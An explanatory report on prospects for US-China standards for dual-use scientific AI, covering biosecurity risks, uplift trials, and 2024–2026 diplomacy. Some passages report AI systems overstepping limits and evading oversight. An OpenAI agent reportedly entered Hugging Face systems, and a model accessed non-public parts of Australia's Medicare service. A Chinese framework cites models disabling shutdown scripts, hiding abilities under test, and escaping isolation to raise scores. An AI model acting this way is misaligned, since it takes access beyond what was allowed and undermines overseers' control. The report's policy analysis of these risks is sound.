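# US-China Cooperation on Standards for Dual-Use Scientific AI

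## What is dual-use scientific AI, and what would standards for it cover?

Dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Scientific AI is artificial intelligence used for research. It includes general models that read papers and write code, specialised tools that design molecules, and laboratories where software chooses the next experiment. Much of it is dual-use. A program that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone else find a poison. Mathematical skill can strengthen or break a cipher, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

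In biology, the United States and China together account for most of the AI models that researchers have described publicly since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 of them. The two governments are strategic rivals, so each has reason to worry about what the other might do with such systems. Both also have reason to worry about non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminals. One possible response is a standards regime, which is a set of shared rules or technical standards, along with the institutions that maintain them and the practices for checking that they are followed.

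Most of the evidence on what these standards would need to cover comes from biology. Chemical risks have had less attention, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

### A protein with a new sequence

Proteins are chains of amino acids, whose order largely determines a protein's shape and function. Lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white, breaks down the walls of bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how ProGen, a model trained on protein sequences, generated new lysozymes that worked about as well as natural ones while sharing as little as 31% of their sequence with them. This is useful to drug developers, who may want a protein that does the same job but keeps longer or provokes a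 weaker immune reaction.

It is also a problem for companies that make DNA to order, which check each order against lists of known dangerous sequences. Someone who can change a protein's sequence while keeping its function could, in principle, rewrite a dangerous protein until it no longer resembles anything on the lists. A team led by Wittmann showed that design tools could produce variants that existing screening did not reliably catch. The team disclosed the flaw responsibly, and revised screening methods then caught far more of the variants.

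The tool performs the same operation whether the use is beneficial or harmful, and it has no information about the purpose. A chatbot can at least decline a request written in plain language, but models of protein and DNA sequences mostly take sequences as input. Chan and colleagues conclude that safety therefore depends mostly on controls outside the model.

### General models, design tools, agents and laboratories

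A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. These models explain papers, plan experiments and help work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in 2025, outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. One such tool, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Unlike chatbots, most of these tools are published by universities, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest biology-specific training runs are about a hundredth of the size of those for frontier models. Rules that identify dangerous models by looking for very large computing clusters would therefore miss nearly all biological design tools.

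AI research agents combine these abilities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines an agentic scientific system as one that plans and carries out multi-step computational research, though it need not interact with the physical world. CRISPR-GPT, an agent for gene editing, helped junior researchers plan and complete successful experiments. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that agents can already choose and run several biological tools in initial tests and warns that agents may reduce the expertise a user needs.

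In an automated laboratory, robots do the bench work. King reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for one that also selects its own experiments and analyses the results within a set field. Such laboratories matter because physical work is slow and expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as generating ideas becomes almost effortless, testing them becomes the bottleneck. The need for physical testing helps designers of safety rules a little, because materials and equipment are handled by people who can check them.

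These systems are already being combined. In one set of laboratory tests, a general model from OpenAI wrote scripts that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA correctly. A rule written for only one kind of system would probably not cover such combinations.

### Where standards could apply

Suppose a university group wants an enzyme that survives heat. The table lists the steps in its project, from the first dataset to the published paper. National rules on biological research already cover some of these steps.

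| Step | What the group does | Possible standard |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gathers protein sequences and measurements | Limits on hazardous data |
| Model | Trains a design tool, or downloads one | Testing before release |
| Design | Generates candidate enzymes, perhaps through an agent | Managed access |
| Material order | Buys DNA that encodes the candidates | Synthesis screening |
| Experiment | Tests the candidates, by hand or with robots | Laboratory logs |
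| Publication | Releases the paper, code and model | Publication review |
| Any step | Notices misuse or a dangerous failure | Incident reports |

Limits on hazardous data keep sensitive material out of training. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Another team later trained the model on such viruses and restored a modest part of the missing ability, so a data limit makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

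Pre-release testing assesses what a model could help malicious users do. Frontier developers now run these tests routinely, each under its own framework. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the frameworks as useful but voluntary and not standardised. Such testing is rare for other biological AI models, and Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models it surveyed.

Managed access means giving a capable tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, bases its framework for biological tools on risk levels, tiers of access and ways to verify users' legitimacy. Chan and colleagues regard access as the most consequential control because the later ones depend on it. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor its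 use, withdraw it or screen its outputs after release. Restricting a tool may not be enough either, because AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate parts of it from public papers and software, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. It applies at the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, and international standards for it already exist. In practice, screening can miss dangerous orders because one supplier may see only part of what a customer buys, and a laboratory with its own benchtop DNA printer may not need a supplier. Chan and colleagues favour sharing information between companies and building tamper-resistant screening into benchtop printers.

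Laboratory logs record which instructions an agent received, which tools it called and what the robots then did. Chan and colleagues propose adding human approval before any step that matters for safety. They also observe that a log's usefulness depends on the process for reading it.

Publication review means assessing whether a result, method or model should be published in full. Researchers in this field already review their own work this way. Epoch AI removed the details of safeguards from its public database and shares them only with people who have a legitimate interest. Before publishing *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the risks of making their trial public.

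Finally, incident reports notify someone who can respond to misuse or failure. Developers can cut off a user or withdraw the model if it runs on their own servers, but the response for an open-weight model is usually to warn others.

### How many biological tools have safeguards?

Every count so far has found that very few biological AI tools have safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 tools had any. The figure appears to come from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which covered more than 360 models and put the share at "fewer than 3%". It also reports that the most capable models tended to have more protection.

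Epoch AI's larger survey found documented safeguards for 3.2% of models, or about 38 out of 1,196. The share was 95% among frontier language models but only 1.4% among all the others. Epoch AI did not judge whether the safeguards work. Its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, which guards against false positives, but software alone screened most of the papers and may have missed some safeguards. Even if the true share were several times higher, most models would still have no safeguards.

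Many of these tools probably need no controls. A model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve is a poor candidate for export-style controls, so a low overall percentage is weak evidence of danger. A more useful finding in the *International AI Safety Report* is that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

These percentages rest on small numbers. The underlying study, the Global Risk Index by the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found more than 1,100 tools and assessed 57 leading ones closely. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 (23%) were rated "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case look. The 61.5% figure represents eight of the 13 Red tools. The rating also partly reflects a tool's availability,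 so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red.

Eight tools is still a worrying number if the ratings are right, because nobody can recall an open release. Chan and colleagues also report that the study found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible its developers had made it, a result that may matter more for policy. It suggests that developers are not systematically restricting access to the more dangerous tools. A standard for deciding what to release would therefore change current practice, whereas a standard requiring frontier companies to test their chatbots would largely formalize what they already do.

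### What the uplift trials measured

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available means, usually an internet search. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, and publishing on the subject can conflict with security law and weapons treaties, so they measure performance on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapists use as a carrier. All participants had internet access, and half also had the then-current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three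 core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That null result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures favored the AI group. It did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. A pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

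Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that part of the difficulty was seeing how a task is done. The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Those models are now more than a year old, and there is no reason to expect these errors to persist. But the study also made the work easier in some ways, since the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project.

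Results for work at a desk are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The study is limited because participants knew which group they were in and a few found some of the questions online.

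Both findings can be true. AI helps novices a great deal with on-screen problems, but in mid-2025 it helped them much less, perhaps hardly at all, with hands-on work. Earlier and smaller trials are just as mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, includes in its comparison an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic with no evidence of uplift and a trial with an uplift ratio of 2.53 for the company's Claude Opus 4 model.

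Some specialists think such trials fail to measure the real risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. But Steph Guerra, who led a later RAND study of countermeasures, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

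Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial from November 2026 that tested whether Beam, an American model, gave a novice more help with a dangerous plan than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The result was not statistically significant and concerned a single pathogen, and Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage. The design matters, however, because the baseline was a rival's model, whereas earlier trials had used the internet. If companies judge a release by what it adds to models already available, each country's releases help to set the other's safety threshold, and that threshold can rise gradually without anyone deciding that it should.

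Another gap in the evidence is how much AI helps trained biologists. Chan and colleagues suspect that people with some university biology gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which covers the Hong trial and similar randomised controlled trials, recommends pilot studies of expert uplift and new trials about every six months. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

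In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help people trying to make weapons. To set a common standard, governments would have to agree on how much doubt is enough to require a safeguard. Regulators could disagree about this in good faith, even after reading the same trials described above.

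### Three levels of cooperation

US-China cooperation on these standards could mean exchanging information, adopting matching rules or accepting binding ones. These require very different things of a government, so whether the two countries could cooperate depends on which meaning applies.

Exchange means sharing practices and experience, such as how to test a model or what went wrong in an incident. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example. The countries listed as nominating experts to its advisory panel include China but not the United States, although researchers at American universities helped write the report. It recommends no particular policy, which presumably makes it easier for governments to take part. Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from countries whose governments may not be talking, also belong at this level. Exchange is feasible if people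 can meet and are free to say something useful, and neither side loses much if it fails.

Matching rules are similar national rules that each country adopts independently. For example, the United States and China might each require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers against comparable lists. Each would police its own companies and could change its law at will. This is feasible where both governments want the rule for their own reasons, which could include fear of terrorism. The rules need to be similar in practice as well as in wording, because a buyer turned away by a strict supplier will look for a lax one.

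Binding rules are mutual obligations that come with verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, members must declare certain chemicals and facilities and admit international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention also binds its members but falls short of this level because it has no inspectorate. Binding rules for scientific AI might forbid the open release of tools above an agreed level of danger and let outsiders confirm the test results. Each side would have to believe that it could catch cheating and that inspections would not expose its secrets to a rival.

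The possible standards need different levels of cooperation. Governments can compare testing methods and incident reports by sharing them. They can require screening through matching laws, because the suppliers are identifiable businesses in their own countries. Open release is the hardest case, because a tool that a laboratory in one country puts online is available everywhere within the hour. Restraint by one side therefore achieves little without restraint by the other. Other countries would also have to take part, since the 57 leading tools in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* come from 24 countries (Zakaria 2026).

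## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Nearly everything the American and Chinese governments have agreed on AI involves exchanging views or information. By early December 2026, they had publicly confirmed two rounds of official AI talks, one in 2024 and one in 2026, and had made one joint statement about nuclear weapons. They had also promised a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government had accepted a rule on AI under which the other could check its compliance.

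### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They ended without a joint statement, a shared project or any new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article. Both sides described the meeting as constructive, but the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

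The two governments sent different kinds of officials. The State Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, led an American team that included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese team came under the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which normally handles diplomatic relations and leaves technical AI negotiations to others. Other Chinese bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, had supporting roles.

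Geopolitechs infers from the guest list that Beijing treated the talks mostly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The list is only indirect evidence of what either government wanted, but the mismatch between the delegations would have made detailed work difficult, because comparing two ways of testing a model requires people on both sides with experience of testing.

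The governments also disagreed about where rules should come from. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The American side would not endorse that, and it preferred to speak of "global consensus" rather than "rules" or "standards". American wariness about common AI standards therefore predates the second Trump administration.

In November 2024, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks with this result. The statement is the closest the two governments have come to a matching rule on AI, since it describes a limit that each would observe in its own forces. Agreeing to it required little of either government, because presumably neither wanted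 software to decide on a nuclear strike, and neither offered the other a way to check. It is a poor model for scientific AI, where many of the people who would have to accept limits work in universities and companies, outside any military chain of command.

After Lima, the official AI talks lapsed. When Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments argued mostly about chip exports and access to computing power.

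### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and access for American beef, but does not mention AI.

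American officials confirmed the plan only in interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and mentioned the jump in ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but thought it was hard to propose them to a country the United States was competing with.

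Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides would meet before Xi's visit to the United States. They met the weekend before the visit, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade with the United States, travelled to lead the Chinese delegation. Bessent pressed the American proposal on AI incidents.

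The arrangement avoided one problem with the Geneva talks, because each side now had a senior economic official who could speak for his president. It also made the AI talks part of an existing series of regular meetings. But trade officials are no better placed than diplomats to compare tests of a biology model, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks. At the September summit the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

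### Two texts of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that night, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

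The US and Chinese governments gave separate accounts of what they agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the AI passage from each in full. The passages are three sentences long and nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. The table shows the differences.

| Point | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
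|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Scope | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel "for SI incidents" | A bilateral channel "for AI incidents" |
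| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The most visible difference between the US and Chinese accounts is the name for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump introduced the new term because he dislikes the old one, and he seems to use it for the whole technology, so for now the difference is probably one of branding.

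The difference could still matter for scientific AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability across most fields. The American text would then exclude almost every biological design tool. Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, is AI but not superintelligent. If the two governments disagreed about whether their dialogue covered such models, each could cite its own text.

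The two texts are broad in scope but commit the governments to little. Officials can "exchange views" on risks and benefits just by meeting and talking. Neither text requires a government to test a model, share a result or change a law.

Both governments "agreed to establish" the incident channel, so it did not exist in September. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. The Chinese list contains a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. An accident with a military AI system might be handled through either channel, and neither government has explained how the two would work together.

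The two governments' statements also differ slightly on timing, since a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both referred to the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the September talks as the first.

### What would count as an incident?

Berkowitz (2026) immediately pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the two governments still had not publicly settled who would staff the channel, what they would report on it, or what either side should do after a warning.

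Each of these affects whether the channel would work. Staffing matters, for example, because a message that an AI agent has left its test environment is useful only if the recipient can judge what that means and reach the people who run the threatened systems. A trade official would need help with both. Several commentators' comparison with the Cold War hotline is a little misleading, because a leader does not need a technical expert to understand that a missile has been launched.

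Neither text obliges the recipient of a warning to reply, help or refrain from retaliating. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. A warning might prevent that mistake, or the recipient might take it for a cover story.

American officials have described the threshold for reporting an incident in at least three ways, which would produce quite different lists of reportable events. Before the summit, the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The September text refers to "SI incidents" without qualification. In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's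 own models.

During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly entered an environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and a Chinese open-weight model helped contain it. If that account is right, the September wording would easily cover the incident. Bessent's version would have the United States give the warning, because the agent was American, but only if officials judged the incident serious. The national-security formula probably would not cover it, because the agent had entered a private company's systems and people had stopped it.

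China would still have had reason to want the warning. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and download other people's, so an agent that had tampered with hosted files could have done harm in China. Using the Chinese model in the response would not have alerted Beijing, because the model was open-weight.

OpenAI itself disclosed the second case. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The system belonged to a government this time, which strengthens the argument for a warning, but a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. China's interest would have been indirect, since a model that entered an Australian system by accident might have entered a Chinese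 one.

Neither event would have to be reported under any of the three formulas, because both governments promised a communication line without promising to use it. In Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent describes a channel that lets either nation alert the other promptly. A government would also have to know about an incident before it could report it, which depends on what it requires of its own companies.

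The word "incident" fits scientific AI especially badly, because the worrying events are often successes. For example, the team that retrained Evo 2 on human viruses was doing research and caused no accident, and nothing malfunctioned when unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography. Such a discovery can affect both countries' security, yet a government that learns of it first may see an advantage in keeping quiet. Misuse is an easier case. If a company caught a terrorist group using its model to plan a pathogen attack, both governments would probably want the warning to go through, and "a serious incident involving its models" would describe the event well enough.

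### How can the United States want an exchange and reject regulation?

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest any official statement has come so far to addressing standards. But it is an American expectation, and EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement lists neither item.

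Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules for AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control.

A remark from September suggests that Trump had not disowned his Treasury secretary's plan. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the state visit that the United States was committed to dialogue but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan, who quotes him, adds that Washington had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. On this view, the two positions are parts of one policy, under which officials may compare testing methods with China because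 each government stays free to ignore what it hears, but may not accept rules that an international body or China could hold them to.

Of the three levels, the United States accepts exchange and refuses binding rules. Kratsios's statement does not rule out matching rules, such as a testing requirement that Congress adopted for domestic reasons.

Trump's objection is narrower than Kratsios's. In a CBS interview released two days before Bessent's speech, he was willing to have guardrails but not ones that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. Explaining a test to Chinese officials does not slow an American company down, but it could reveal something about what American models can do, which is a reason to expect the first exchanges to stay general.

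A less flattering explanation is that Trump and his officials say different things to different audiences and have no settled policy. The timing is slight evidence against this, because Kratsios drew his line in the same week that the White House announced the dialogue, well before anyone had to reconcile Bessent's statements with Trump's.

It is unclear whether the line can hold. If American and Chinese officials compare their tests for biological uplift, someone will eventually ask what result should stop a release. If both governments give the same answer and each expects the other to keep to it, they will have a common standard in practice, even if neither has signed anything. Kratsios may have had this drift in mind.

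Human control is the one subject on which the two sides keep using similar words. It was the substance of the Lima statement, Bessent put it on his agenda, and Xi returned to it in Shenzhen. It is a promising theme for general agents but less useful for biological design tools, because a person who asks such a tool for a dangerous protein is fully in control of the tool.

There appears to be no public record that the exchange promised for November took place. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the two governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so either government could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, though that would be very different from experts comparing tests.

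Officials may have met privately in November, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that no talks took place. But China's state news agency quickly publicised the September AI talks in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), and it could easily have announced a similar meeting in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

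### Biology in the official texts

Neither biology nor scientific research appears in the AI passages of the official texts. The American and Chinese statements of September mention no field of use. The Lima statement concerns nuclear weapons. The only pathogen mentioned in the White House fact sheet from May is avian influenza, in a line about poultry exports.

Some official remarks are broad enough to cover a terrorist using a biological design tool. In May, Bessent expressed concern about non-state actors, and in September, Xi suggested to Trump that the two countries guard together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". Trump has also praised the medical cures that AI may bring. But the people who name biosecurity as a subject for the talks are outside experts, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

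The omission may be innocent, since diplomats often choose broad wording so that they can decide later what to discuss. "Risks and benefits" can include biology if both sides want it to, and neither text would stop an American official from raising DNA synthesis screening at the next meeting.

The two governments were more specific about fentanyl at the same summit. The White House welcomed China's decision to add export controls on two more chemicals used to make the opioid, and the Chinese list records joint investigations and dozens of arrests. For biological AI, the two governments have not yet named a single tool, capability or pathogen. RAND's index of biological tools is an example of the kind of list they would need, but they would first have to agree on the ratings.

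## Do the two governments see the same dangers, and what do they require at home?

The official talks don't make clear whether the two governments are worried about the same dangers, but their domestic documents are more informative. American and Chinese officials describe AI-assisted hacking in much the same way. Chinese regulators have written more than American ones about AI escaping human control, while the United States has gone further in checking orders for synthetic DNA. Neither country appears to have a binding national rule specifically for biological design tools.

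### Hacking

In June 2026 Trump issued two directives on AI security. The first, an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals only with cyber risk. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and code-protecting service, to use secret tests to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no licensing scheme. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, a model with expert knowledge of virology but only ordinary hacking skills would not be covered.

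The order was a change of course for an administration that had begun by dismantling its predecessor's AI rules. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, including reports of models bypassing their guardrails and the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find software flaws.

China's fullest official list of AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The committee warns that attackers can now launch complex attacks by typing instructions in ordinary language, that defences built on fixed rules are falling behind, and that an agent with a legitimate task may start an attack by itself. American officials could agree with most of these warnings.

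But each government also worries about threats from the other. The day before TC260 published the framework, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Trump's second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI that threatens the United States. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors as the logical place to start cooperating. For hacking, that covers only the danger from criminals and terrorists, and a rule about the rest would restrict what the two states do to each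 other.

### Biology and chemistry

Biology is almost the reverse case, because the official AI documents barely mention it but the two governments' interests conflict less. Neither of Trump's June directives mentions biology or chemistry. Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), doesn't mention them either, although he devoted one of its four main points to safety and called for measures against malicious use.

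A 2023 order from the Biden White House called for tests of whether AI made it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Chan and colleagues note. Trump revoked that order, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that AI could open new routes to making dangerous pathogens. In China, the second version of TC260's framework (2025) listed misuse for such weapons as a risk, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference urged cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, as Xiao notes. By contrast, the preface to the 2026 framework singles out cyberattacks, the spread of digital risks into the physical world, and AI that improves itself.

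Chinese scholars are more direct. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), a collection by Tsinghua researchers, Xiao argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. This is a good argument, though the collection does not represent the Chinese government's position.

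Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that researchers reversed within hours to search for toxicity instead of avoiding it. It generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons, some of them new. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose lists of controlled chemicals give them a common starting point, but those lists cannot name molecules that nobody has thought of yet.

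The limited wording on biology in AI documents may reflect who wrote them more than how much the governments care about it. In both countries, health, agriculture and science agencies oversee dangerous biology, while cyber and security officials have led on AI.

### Loss of control

China's official warnings about AI escaping human control have grown more specific each year. The Straits Times traces them to TC260's first framework, in September 2024, which did not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The second version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.

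In the third version, TC260 draws on behaviour that has already been reported. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others hid their abilities when they detected a test. The committee also mentions models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds much like what the OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face.

Xi took up the theme too, calling in his Shanghai speech for measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically. She doubts it proves that China's leaders share the worries of researchers abroad about models with goals of their own. In a party essay published the day before, human control had a broader meaning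 that included preserving people's judgement and power.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take this for the journal's own view. The essay does not ask anyone to slow down and is weak evidence about future regulation, but it is better evidence that Chinese officials can now raise the subject in talks without political risk.

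American policy treats control mainly as a matter of engineering and procurement. The White House memorandum requires AI adopted by national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders research to achieve this. It does not discuss AI that seeks power. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

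Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, points out in the DigiChina forum that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrates on how companies apply them. Beijing may therefore not take the danger more seriously than Washington does. Lu also links China's new emphasis on the danger to Chinese models approaching the frontier, since a country that wants to lead on AI has to address other countries' fears. Concern about the danger and the desire to lead could both support common standards, though the desire to lead might become a weaker motive once other countries had adopted Chinese models.

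### American rules

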